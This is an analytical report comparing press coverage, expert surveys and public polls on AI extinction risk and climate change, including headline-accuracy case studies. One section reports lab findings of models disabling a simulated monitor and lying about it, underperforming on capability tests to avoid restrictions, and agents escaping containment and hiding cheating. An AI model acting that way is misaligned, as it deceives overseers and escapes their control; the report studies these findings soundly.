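Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences to find out what role AI played. They found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. The annotators agreed on more than 75% of sentences and both saw the same large shift, so its direction is fairly reliable. Much of the rise came from specific abuses such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these threats presumably concerned extinction, but the published totals do not count it separately.

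Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure "AI anxiety" rather than tone. They define it as the unease that comes from presenting AI as an alien force, opaque and independent of people. They scored 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months, taken from ten newspapers in Spain, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, on nine features. These included whether AI is the one acting, whether it takes a verb that normally describes a person, and whether the headline mentions dangers such as an uprising. They combined the features into one index with principal component analysis, a method that reduces many correlated measures to a few.

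After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59% overall. It fell by 6.82% in the five national papers and rose by 61.41% in the five regional ones. The regional rise is probably due in part to higher-scoring papers supplying more of the sample. Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss the individual rises of four of the regional papers, which range from 16% to 59%, all smaller than the rise for the group. The Manchester Evening News, which had the highest score of all ten papers, published 27 times as many AI headlines as before, while La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest, published only twice as many.

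The index is also an imprecise measure of fear. Its nine features are only weakly correlated, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Several of the features, such as pronouns and easy wording, are signs of clickbait, so a headline about human extinction might score lower than a conversational one about homework.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also ran ordinary sentiment analysis on the same headlines and found that negative ones became more common after ChatGPT's release, but positive ones still outnumbered them. Roe and Perkins found far more danger than promise in their sample, even though both samples include the Guardian in the first five months of 2023. At least some of the difference comes from the coding. One of the sentiment tools could only label headlines positive or negative, so a plain product announcement could count as positive. Roe and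 Perkins had a separate category for explanatory headlines, which held 26% of their sample.

The choice of subject also affects the results. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) covers 498 hand-coded articles, all about AI in companies, where favourable stories are likely. In the table, the unfavourable figure for Roe and Perkins is the sum of "impending danger" and a smaller category for errors and misuse.

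| Study | Texts | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, January–May 2023 | 13% | 48% |
| Constructive Institute | 498 Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 | 47% | at most 21% |
| Sanchis | Leading outlets worldwide, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | Leading outlets worldwide, January–June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

Just before the September warnings, the press was becoming more critical of AI but was not generally alarmed about it. In Sanchis's figures, the negative share of coverage more than doubled within about a year, driven by stories about warfare, cybercrime, lawsuits and jobs. Favourable articles were still more common, and she described the treatment of risks as "moderate rather than alarmist", though somewhat more severe in Europe. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports of harm into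 14 themes and found that some were gaining coverage, some were losing it, and others came and went.

### Who gets quoted

Company leaders supply most of the voices. In Sanchis's sample for the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the main commentators and other senior executives 25%, followed by regulators (22%) and academics (14%). Campaign groups and think tanks together made up 3%, and trade unions 1%. (Her summary gives chief executives "almost half", which doesn't match her own chart, so the exact shares deserve some caution.)

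A few experts get much of the attention in news about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research by J. Scott Brennen and others on 30 years of US and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space. Women made up 6% of the experts, and people from industry had an advantage over academics. A small group of reporters also writes a disproportionate share of the news. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four outlets over 11 years.

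Stories that rely on industry sources tend to be more favourable. *Disappointment or hype* found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Sanchis found that coverage was most positive when it included chief executives and most negative when it included journalists as commentators.

Stories about extinction used to have different sources. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking recur in Nerlich's UK articles. Elon Musk appears more often from 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton first appears in 2023. Nerlich identified these names by reading and did not count quotations. Most of them were academics, and few had built AI systems. By September 2026, the people giving the warnings worked, or had recently worked, at the leading labs, so heavy reliance on company sources no longer guarantees reassuring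 coverage. Dario Amodei, known partly for his warnings of catastrophe, alone had 17% of the mentions among leading voices in Sanchis's sample.

None of these studies has a category for critics, such as Emily Bender, who think talk of extinction is a distraction. Some will be counted as academics and others as campaigners, so their share can't be more than modest, but nobody has measured it.

### AI coverage and climate coverage

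The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado searches archives such as Lexis Nexis and Factiva for coverage of "climate change or global warming" by 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. Climate coverage fell by 14% in 2025, to 38% below its 2021 peak, according to *Climate Coverage Falls As Risks Rise* (2026). MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reported that newspapers published 25% less climate coverage in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The gap had begun to narrow by the summer, and coverage in July was only 9% below the previous July, according to MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026).

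AI coverage, by contrast, has risen. Ryazanov and colleagues counted 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 a month after it. Growth has evidently continued since. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that coverage of harmful incidents has increased but has shrunk as a share of all AI news, so total AI coverage must have grown faster.

These opposite trends do not show that AI displaced climate change in the news. *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (Lee, 2026) linked the fall in climate coverage to political turmoil and climate denial by institutions. *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* does not settle on a cause. It also warns that MeCCO's data have limitations, though its author knows of no better source.

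It is harder to say which topic gets more coverage, because no published study appears to count both in the same outlets with comparable search terms. The choice of terms can reverse the answer. Take the 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected from 27 countries, and suppose that the same outlets published 10,000 articles on climate change in the same period. The 10,000 is an invented number, but the AI figures are real:

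| What counts as AI coverage | Articles | Compared with 10,000 on climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any article on AI | 42,853 | AI gets 4.3 times as much |
| Articles that report harms or risks from AI | 16,312 | AI gets 1.6 times as much |
| Articles that raise existential risk from AI | about 1,180 | Climate gets 8.5 times as much |

The first comparison favours AI because "climate change" names a problem, while "AI" names a technology that can come up in a review of a new phone. A search for "energy" would be a closer match to the search for "AI". The last comparison favours climate, since far fewer climate articles would count if they also had to mention human extinction. The middle comparison is the fairest, though it depends on what counts as a harm. The climate search also misses articles that refer only to the "climate crisis" or to a heatwave, because they contain neither of MeCCO's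 phrases.

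## How headlines differ from technical accounts of AI and climate risk

Judging whether the press reports a warning accurately requires comparing the headline with the post, report or survey behind it, not just counting articles. Among a handful of AI stories since 2023, one headline was badly wrong, several were fair, and one was calmer than its source. These are too few to show how often headlines distort warnings, but they do show how the distortion happens.

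### Coxon's sentence

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied with his own ten-year estimate.

Outlets condensed the two posts differently. The headlines in the table come from Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026); Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026); TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026); and Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026). The last row is a sentence from the Associated Press wire story, which PBS and Fortune (2026) both ran.

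| Text | Whose belief or warning | How likely | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon's post | "The people building AI" | "Could" happen | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's reply | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Welch's headline | Coxon | "Could" happen | End of the decade |
| Axios headline | "Anthropic insiders" | "Could" happen | No date |
| TechSpot headline | Coxon | "Could" happen | No date |
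| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 |
| Wire story | "Some" who work on AI | "Could threaten human life" | End of the decade |

Chen's headline, on the small site Auton AI News, is the least accurate of these. It attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon, changes "more than 10%" to exactly 10%, and shortens the period from ten years to about four. If the annual risk is constant and the total over ten years is 10%, the total over the first four years is only about 4%. The article attributes both statements correctly, so the mistake came from combining them in the headline.

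Welch's headline made Coxon's claim sound like only his own opinion, although it also mentioned that current staff agreed. Outsiders had been saying for years that AI could kill everyone, and Coxon's news was that people inside the labs believe this too but continue to build AI.

The Axios headline is fair, since Hubinger had written almost exactly that. The article's opening sentence is less fair, because it attributes a deadline of "this decade" to three researchers, and Hubinger's was longer. TechSpot's headline is also fair. Coxon's main complaint was about racing, and leaving out the date weakens the claim, if anything.

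The wire story is milder than its source. "Threaten human life" is much weaker than "kill us all", because it could describe a single fatal accident. "Some" is also weaker than "the people building AI", though perhaps more accurate, because nobody knows how many developers agree with him. Newspapers and broadcasters across the United States use Associated Press copy, so this milder version probably reached far more people than Chen's did.

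None of these headlines includes Hubinger's explanation of what worried him. According to NDTV, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that his concern was superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. His 10% presumably already allows for the chance that this never happens, but a reader who hasn't seen his explanation could easily think he meant today's chatbots. Stanciuc had a similar complaint about summaries of Coxon, who had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

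Lack of space is a poor excuse for what the headline on Welch's article left out. A shorter headline, "AI's builders think it could kill us all by 2030, researcher says", would have kept every part of Coxon's sentence.

### When "catastrophe" sounds like extinction

In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They wrote in the executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary does not mention extinction. Its examples of malicious use include fraud, disinformation and biotechnology. The panel also wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

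*Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, keeps the panel's "may" in its headline and adds a condition, "unchecked", that fits the panel's argument. The headline of Moon (2026), *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, reports a real but much less frightening finding. Someone who read only that headline would not guess that the panel had used the word "catastrophic".

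*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reported the panel's "startling conclusion" that no one can guarantee AI won't do such harm. The wording matches a remark by Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, that science "currently cannot guarantee" it. His remark appears in the accompanying press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes. Saying that AI could cause such harm is logically very close to saying that we can't guarantee it won't, but it sounds like a discovery about AI rather than an admission about the state of the science.

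None of these outlets changed "catastrophic" to "extinction", but readers may do so because "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see how the group answered. They judged that, if current trends continue, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The definition of catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so this result is less close to Hubinger's estimate than it sounds. Several hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but it would be about one in every 8,000 people.

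### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks of AI as a "normal technology", so the report is a better guide to where experts disagree than any single warning.

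Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that ignores an instruction doesn't qualify. They think this would require three things at once. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to other computers. They would also need a tendency to use that ability. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for example with access to power grids or financial systems.

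Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control, but the more common worry is that flawed training will give it that tendency. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

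The evidence on abilities comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Others did worse on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not bring about loss of control.

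Bengio and colleagues give no probability for the risk from future AI systems, and call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". They write that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experts disagree because they have different expectations about how capable AI will become, how it will behave and where people will use it.

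Their evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. They had seen the worrying behaviours mainly in laboratory settings, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given after the break-outs of summer 2026, described AI agents from leading companies that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. These incidents fall well short of the definition of loss of control, since people could still stop the agents, but they make it harder to call the abilities needed for it hypothetical.

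### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A New Scientist headline in January 2024 read "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The figure came from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those with working addresses.

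The 5% figure came from a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The headline mentioned only extinction. A respondent might have been thinking of a future in which everyone is alive but people no longer run the world. The question also had no deadline.

The 5% is also a median, and the answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to this question and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. Ten invented answers show how the median and mean can differ so much: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. With answers this spread out, neither figure represents a shared view.

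The wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10%, twice that for the broader question, although this outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The narrower question probably helped people picture how it might happen. Wording affected forecasts of AI progress even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since their forecasts shifted by 69 years with the phrasing, their estimates of extinction risk are probably imprecise too.

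The 85% who did not reply may also have skewed the result. It is too high if worried researchers were keener to answer, and too low if they were tired of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. An audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before an event about AI risk, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend such an event and AI Impacts' respondents had not, so the gap between the two groups' answers is an upper limit on what self-selection might do to an email survey.

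In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Kauk also asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and most fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among people. He thinks the models are largely repeating what people have written, and warns that they may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

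Researchers also simplify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one of the AI Impacts results as a "14.4% extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment as New Scientist did. It also lists well-known people's estimates, from Yann LeCun's below 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, and notes that definitions of "doom" vary. It lists Paul Christiano at 46%, but in the 2023 post that the figure comes from, this was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His probability of most people dying was 20%.

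O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They instead asked 4,260 researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

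This result helps correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with the end of the world, but it has limits. A separate category for worries about alignment and control got 4%, and some of those answers could be about the same danger. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. Most importantly, the survey was published in March 2026, but people answered it in June and July 2024, before the AI agents that frightened Coxon's colleagues existed. Nobody has published a comparable survey since the summer of 2026.

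The two surveys are compatible because O'Donovan and colleagues measured salience, while AI Impacts measured probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster at some unknown date, and a near certainty of fake videos at the next election, might reasonably name the videos. The 3% therefore doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is impossible, nor does the 5% show that researchers are preoccupied with it.

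Researchers are sometimes less worried about AI than the public is. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rate 71 possible developments in AI, and the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. The people who sign warnings are only one group within the field.

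### What climate projections rest on

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, bases its account on measurements, which show that the Earth's surface was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century. The IPCC attributes essentially all of this warming to human activity. The underlying physics is old and well tested, and any suitably equipped laboratory can confirm that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation.

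Climate models also have a record that people can check. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations. Four more matched after the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions, which depend on economics and politics rather than physics. No one could check a forecast of human extinction this way, because no one would survive to do it, but people could check the forecaster's predictions about intermediate steps.

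IPCC authors use defined terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, covers the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. When IPCC authors write that doubling carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, readers can look up what "likely" means. Bengio and colleagues have no equivalent scale for loss of control, so they refer to "some experts" and "others".

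The contrast is one of degree, because confidence ratings are also expert judgements, and they get weaker for the most frightening outcomes. The IPCC has only medium confidence that the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe will not collapse abruptly before 2100. Precise language in a report also doesn't prevent misleading headlines. In 2018 the IPCC found that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". It presented a milestone towards one temperature target as a deadline for limiting catastrophe, much as Chen turned Hubinger's decade into 2030.

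### Why no past cases does not mean no risk

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, experiments on those that do, and expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities when there is no past frequency to calculate them from. The fact that AI has never caused human extinction is not grounds for dismissing these estimates, because anyone alive to check the record would find no extinction in it, whether the risk was large or small.

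A short record is also weak evidence even for dangers that people could survive and count. Suppose ten years of powerful AI pass without a catastrophe. If the risk were 26% a year, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% standard, ten years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only annual risks above 26%. That calculation assumes the risk stays the same each year, but people who worry about AI expect later systems to be more dangerous.

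Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that the fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. AI researchers have no comparable theory that would let them calculate from a system's design whether it will pursue the goals they intended.

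They can break the question into steps. The invented probabilities below, for one sceptical and one pessimistic person, cover Bengio and colleagues' three conditions and a fourth added here. Each figure assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems become able to undermine human control | 20% | 90% |
| They tend to use that ability | 10% | 70% |
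| People deploy them where they can do so | 20% | 80% |
| The result is extinction and not something less | 10% | 60% |
| All four | 0.04% | 30% |

Neither person is certain of anything, and yet their answers differ by a factor of about 750. This is why one number is misleading. "10%" gives no clue about which step its author is worried about, what would change their mind, or whether they have extinction or disempowerment in mind. A range with a date, a definition and the main assumption would be more informative and would still fit in the first paragraph of a news story. (The method has a weakness of its own, which is that multiplying the steps of one scenario leaves out all the other ways in which things could go wrong.)

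### Whether climate change could cause extinction

Climate scientists rarely predict human extinction. The IPCC's latest full assessment, completed in 2023, describes rising deaths from heat, hunger and disease, and the loss of many other species, but gives no probability of human extinction. Jim Skea, who became the panel's chair that year, told Der Spiegel that the world wouldn't end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, but would be more dangerous.

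In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called the possibility of global collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored" and asked for more research on warming of 3°C or more. They were concerned that famine, war, disease and extreme weather could make each other worse in ways that studies of one danger at a time would miss, but they did not argue that extinction was likely. Matthew Burgess and other critics replied that researchers already studied extreme warming a great deal, often in scenarios with implausibly high emissions.

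The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few people to have put numbers on both dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), he guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Both numbers are one person's judgement, and the second has all the problems of Hubinger's estimate. Still, people who study extinction commonly rank AI as the greater existential risk. They can do so without thinking that climate change is a minor problem, because a disaster can kill many millions of people without killing everyone.

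### Hinton's comparison

On 5 May 2023, days after he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. The headline, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change*, kept his caution but omitted his remark that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, which he called "a huge risk too". "Urgent" could refer to how bad a danger is, how soon it will arrive, how sure we are of it or whether we know what to do, and AI and climate change compare differently on each.

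If extinction is a real possibility, AI could do more harm than climate change, because losing everyone, including all future generations, would be worse than even very severe warming. The objection is that this compares the worst imaginable outcome for AI with the expected one for climate change. The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from just four causes, and that estimate doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new kind of machine.

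Hinton thought the danger from AI was close enough that people should be working very hard on it immediately, and by 2026 several insiders were talking about a decade or less. Those dates are guesses, and people have often wrongly predicted when AI would reach a milestone. Climate change is slower, but it also has deadlines. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to warming that later generations can't easily undo. In late 2025 the Global Carbon Project estimated that about four more years of emissions at the current rate would use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. That is about as soon as Coxon's "end of the decade", and the evidence for it is far better.

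Climate change is far more certain than AI extinction risk. It is already happening, and the remaining doubts are mostly about how bad it will get. It is reasonable to act on uncertain dangers, as people do when they buy fire insurance, but insurers know how often houses burn down. Without a similar figure for AI, it is hard to say how much protection is justified, though some clearly is.

Hinton's own argument was that the remedy for climate change is clearer: "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Three years later, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A distant danger can require work today if a solution takes decades to find. But a known remedy can also make a problem more urgent, because money spent on replacing coal has a fairly predictable benefit,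 while money spent on alignment may achieve nothing.

The contrast is also less sharp than Hinton made it sound. The equally simple remedy for AI is to stop building more powerful systems, as the pause letter had called for two months earlier. Hinton told Reuters that this was "utterly unrealistic". Much the same is true of "just stop burning carbon", which countries have failed to do for more than thirty years. In both cases the remedy is clear, and the hard part is getting governments and companies to adopt it. AI differs in that nobody knows how to keep its benefits without the danger, whereas wind and solar power can supply electricity without burning carbon.

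Hinton's remark is therefore strongest as a reason to put far more money and effort into learning how to control AI, which he asked for in the same interview. It is much weaker as a ranking of the two dangers, and it gives no reason to do less about climate change.

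## Surveys that compare worry about AI with worry about climate change

Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends heavily on the question. In October 2026, Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* reported that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. Two years earlier, when British adults were asked to name likely causes of human extinction, more than six times as many named climate change as AI.

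### Surveys that ask about both dangers

Each year, Chapman University in California asks a national sample of Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things, including sharks and corrupt officials, and ranks each fear by the share who are afraid or very afraid. In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7%.

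Chapman published these results on 20 October, six weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but the 1,221 respondents had answered in April, according to the Japanese site カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). The survey therefore shows how people felt about AI before the summer's break-outs and September's warnings, including Coxon's.

The table compares the 2026 results with those in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). The two entries marked "at most" follow from the rankings, because both fears ranked in the top 25 in 2026 but outside the top ten.

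| Share afraid or very afraid | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% | 49.2% | at most 47.3% |
| Global warming and climate change | 47.7% | 48.8% | at most 47.3% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | not asked | 51.9% |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | not asked | 49.7% |
| Whichever fear came tenth | 52.5% | 52.7% | 47.3% |

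Only one AI fear, about jobs, appears in Chapman's survey in all three years from 2024 to 2026, and it has stayed close to fear of climate change. Climate change was 0.9 points ahead in 2024, AI was 0.4 points ahead in 2025, and, according to Marketplace, climate change was narrowly ahead again in 2026. The survey's margin of error is 3.5 to 4 points, so these changes in order mean little. Other AI fears passed climate change in 2026 because the researchers had added new questions about AI, as Ayhan explains in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*. The researchers did not ask about AI's effect on politics in 2025, so nobody knows how many people feared it then.

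It was also easier to reach the top ten in 2026. Seven of the other eight fears on the list had fallen since 2025, and only fear of another world war had risen. Fear of AI's threat to politics, at 51.9%, would have ranked thirteenth in 2025, and fear of its threat to the economy, at 49.7%, would have ranked seventeenth. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist, warned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story" because many fears had declined.

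Her warning appears in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), whose full headline says that Americans fear AI more than a loved one getting cancer. Chapman asked about loved ones becoming seriously ill, and 51.8% were afraid of it. The headline therefore depends on one AI fear scoring 0.1 points higher, a difference of about one person in a sample of 1,221. The other AI fear in the top ten ranked below a loved one's illness.

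The British research firm Public First ran a much larger survey outside the United States, polling more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, write that AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. They describe climate change, inflation and war as established worries that AI has now joined, and do not list climate change among the issues AI overtook.

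The countries differed greatly. People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Most of the surveys that follow are American, so they are a poor guide to what people worldwide think about AI.

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. Climate change came first, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). A quarter named asteroids or other cosmic events, and 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters.

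### Why the rankings disagree

One reason is that Chapman's questions are prompted, while Rethink Priorities left people to think of AI themselves. A 2023 YouGov poll in Britain shows how much this matters. It also asked about causes of extinction, but let people pick up to three from a list. Its respondents chose AI about twice as often as Rethink Priorities' respondents did, and climate change much less often.

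The second difference is puzzling, since including climate change in a list should not make people less likely to choose it. Rethink Priorities found a likely explanation: nearly all of its own respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. If everyone had given exactly three or exactly two, climate change would have made up about 19% of the answers in both surveys (58 of every 300 in the unprompted survey and 38 of every 200 in the prompted one).

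| | Unprompted, 2024 | Prompted, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who named climate change | 58% | 38% |
| People who named AI | 9% | 17% |
| Answers per person (approximate) | 3 | 2 |
| Climate change as a share of all answers | 19% | 19% |
| AI as a share of all answers | 3% | 8.5% |

Measured this way, the list made no difference to climate change's share and nearly tripled AI's. People may already have climate change in mind, whereas many find extinction from AI plausible only after someone mentions it. Another possibility, which Rethink Priorities also raises, is that people do think of AI but feel silly writing it down. That would fit the taboo that David Krueger described among researchers. The surveys were also a year apart, so some of the difference could be a real change in opinion.

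The surveys also covered different kinds of harm. Someone can fear what faked videos will do to politics without believing that AI will kill anyone. That person would count as afraid of AI in Chapman's survey, but would have no reason to mention AI in the Rethink Priorities survey, which was about extinction. The choice of question matters less for climate change, because many people seem to regard it as both a present nuisance and a possible end of the world. Most specialists don't share the second view, so a survey on extinction can put climate change far ahead of AI without showing which is more likely to cause it.

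People also report less worry about themselves than about society. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), found that 27% of American workers in September 2026 worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. But in a Napolitan News Service (2025) poll, 77% of registered voters were very or somewhat concerned about AI taking jobs from American workers in general. The gap is smaller for climate change. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 48.8% feared climate change and 41.5% feared its effects where they live. The comparison is rough because the two AI figures come from different pollsters who asked different groups of people. The pattern still matters for politics, because people are less likely to base their vote on a danger they expect to fall on someone else.

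### Worry about AI and extinction since 2023

Most polls on AI and human extinction do not mention climate change, but they show that many people say they are worried about AI. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, found that most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. Several pollsters asked about the danger again within a month of his resignation.

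The Politico figures in the table are from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The others are from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

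| Poll | Date | Opinion | Share of Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk of advanced AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| CBS News | published 18 September | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | most |
| Quinnipiac | published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC | published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

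The difference between 63% and 73% in polls two weeks apart does not show that worry rose, because the questions differed. Politico respondents judged how large a risk is, while Quinnipiac respondents said how they felt about something that "could potentially" happen. A person who thinks the chance is 2% could reasonably call that a low risk and still be somewhat concerned. The AP-NORC question is not about extinction, and people may think AI is moving too fast for their jobs or their children's schools. These differences in the questions also mean that none of these polls can be compared with the Yahoo/YouGov one to show that worry grew over the year.

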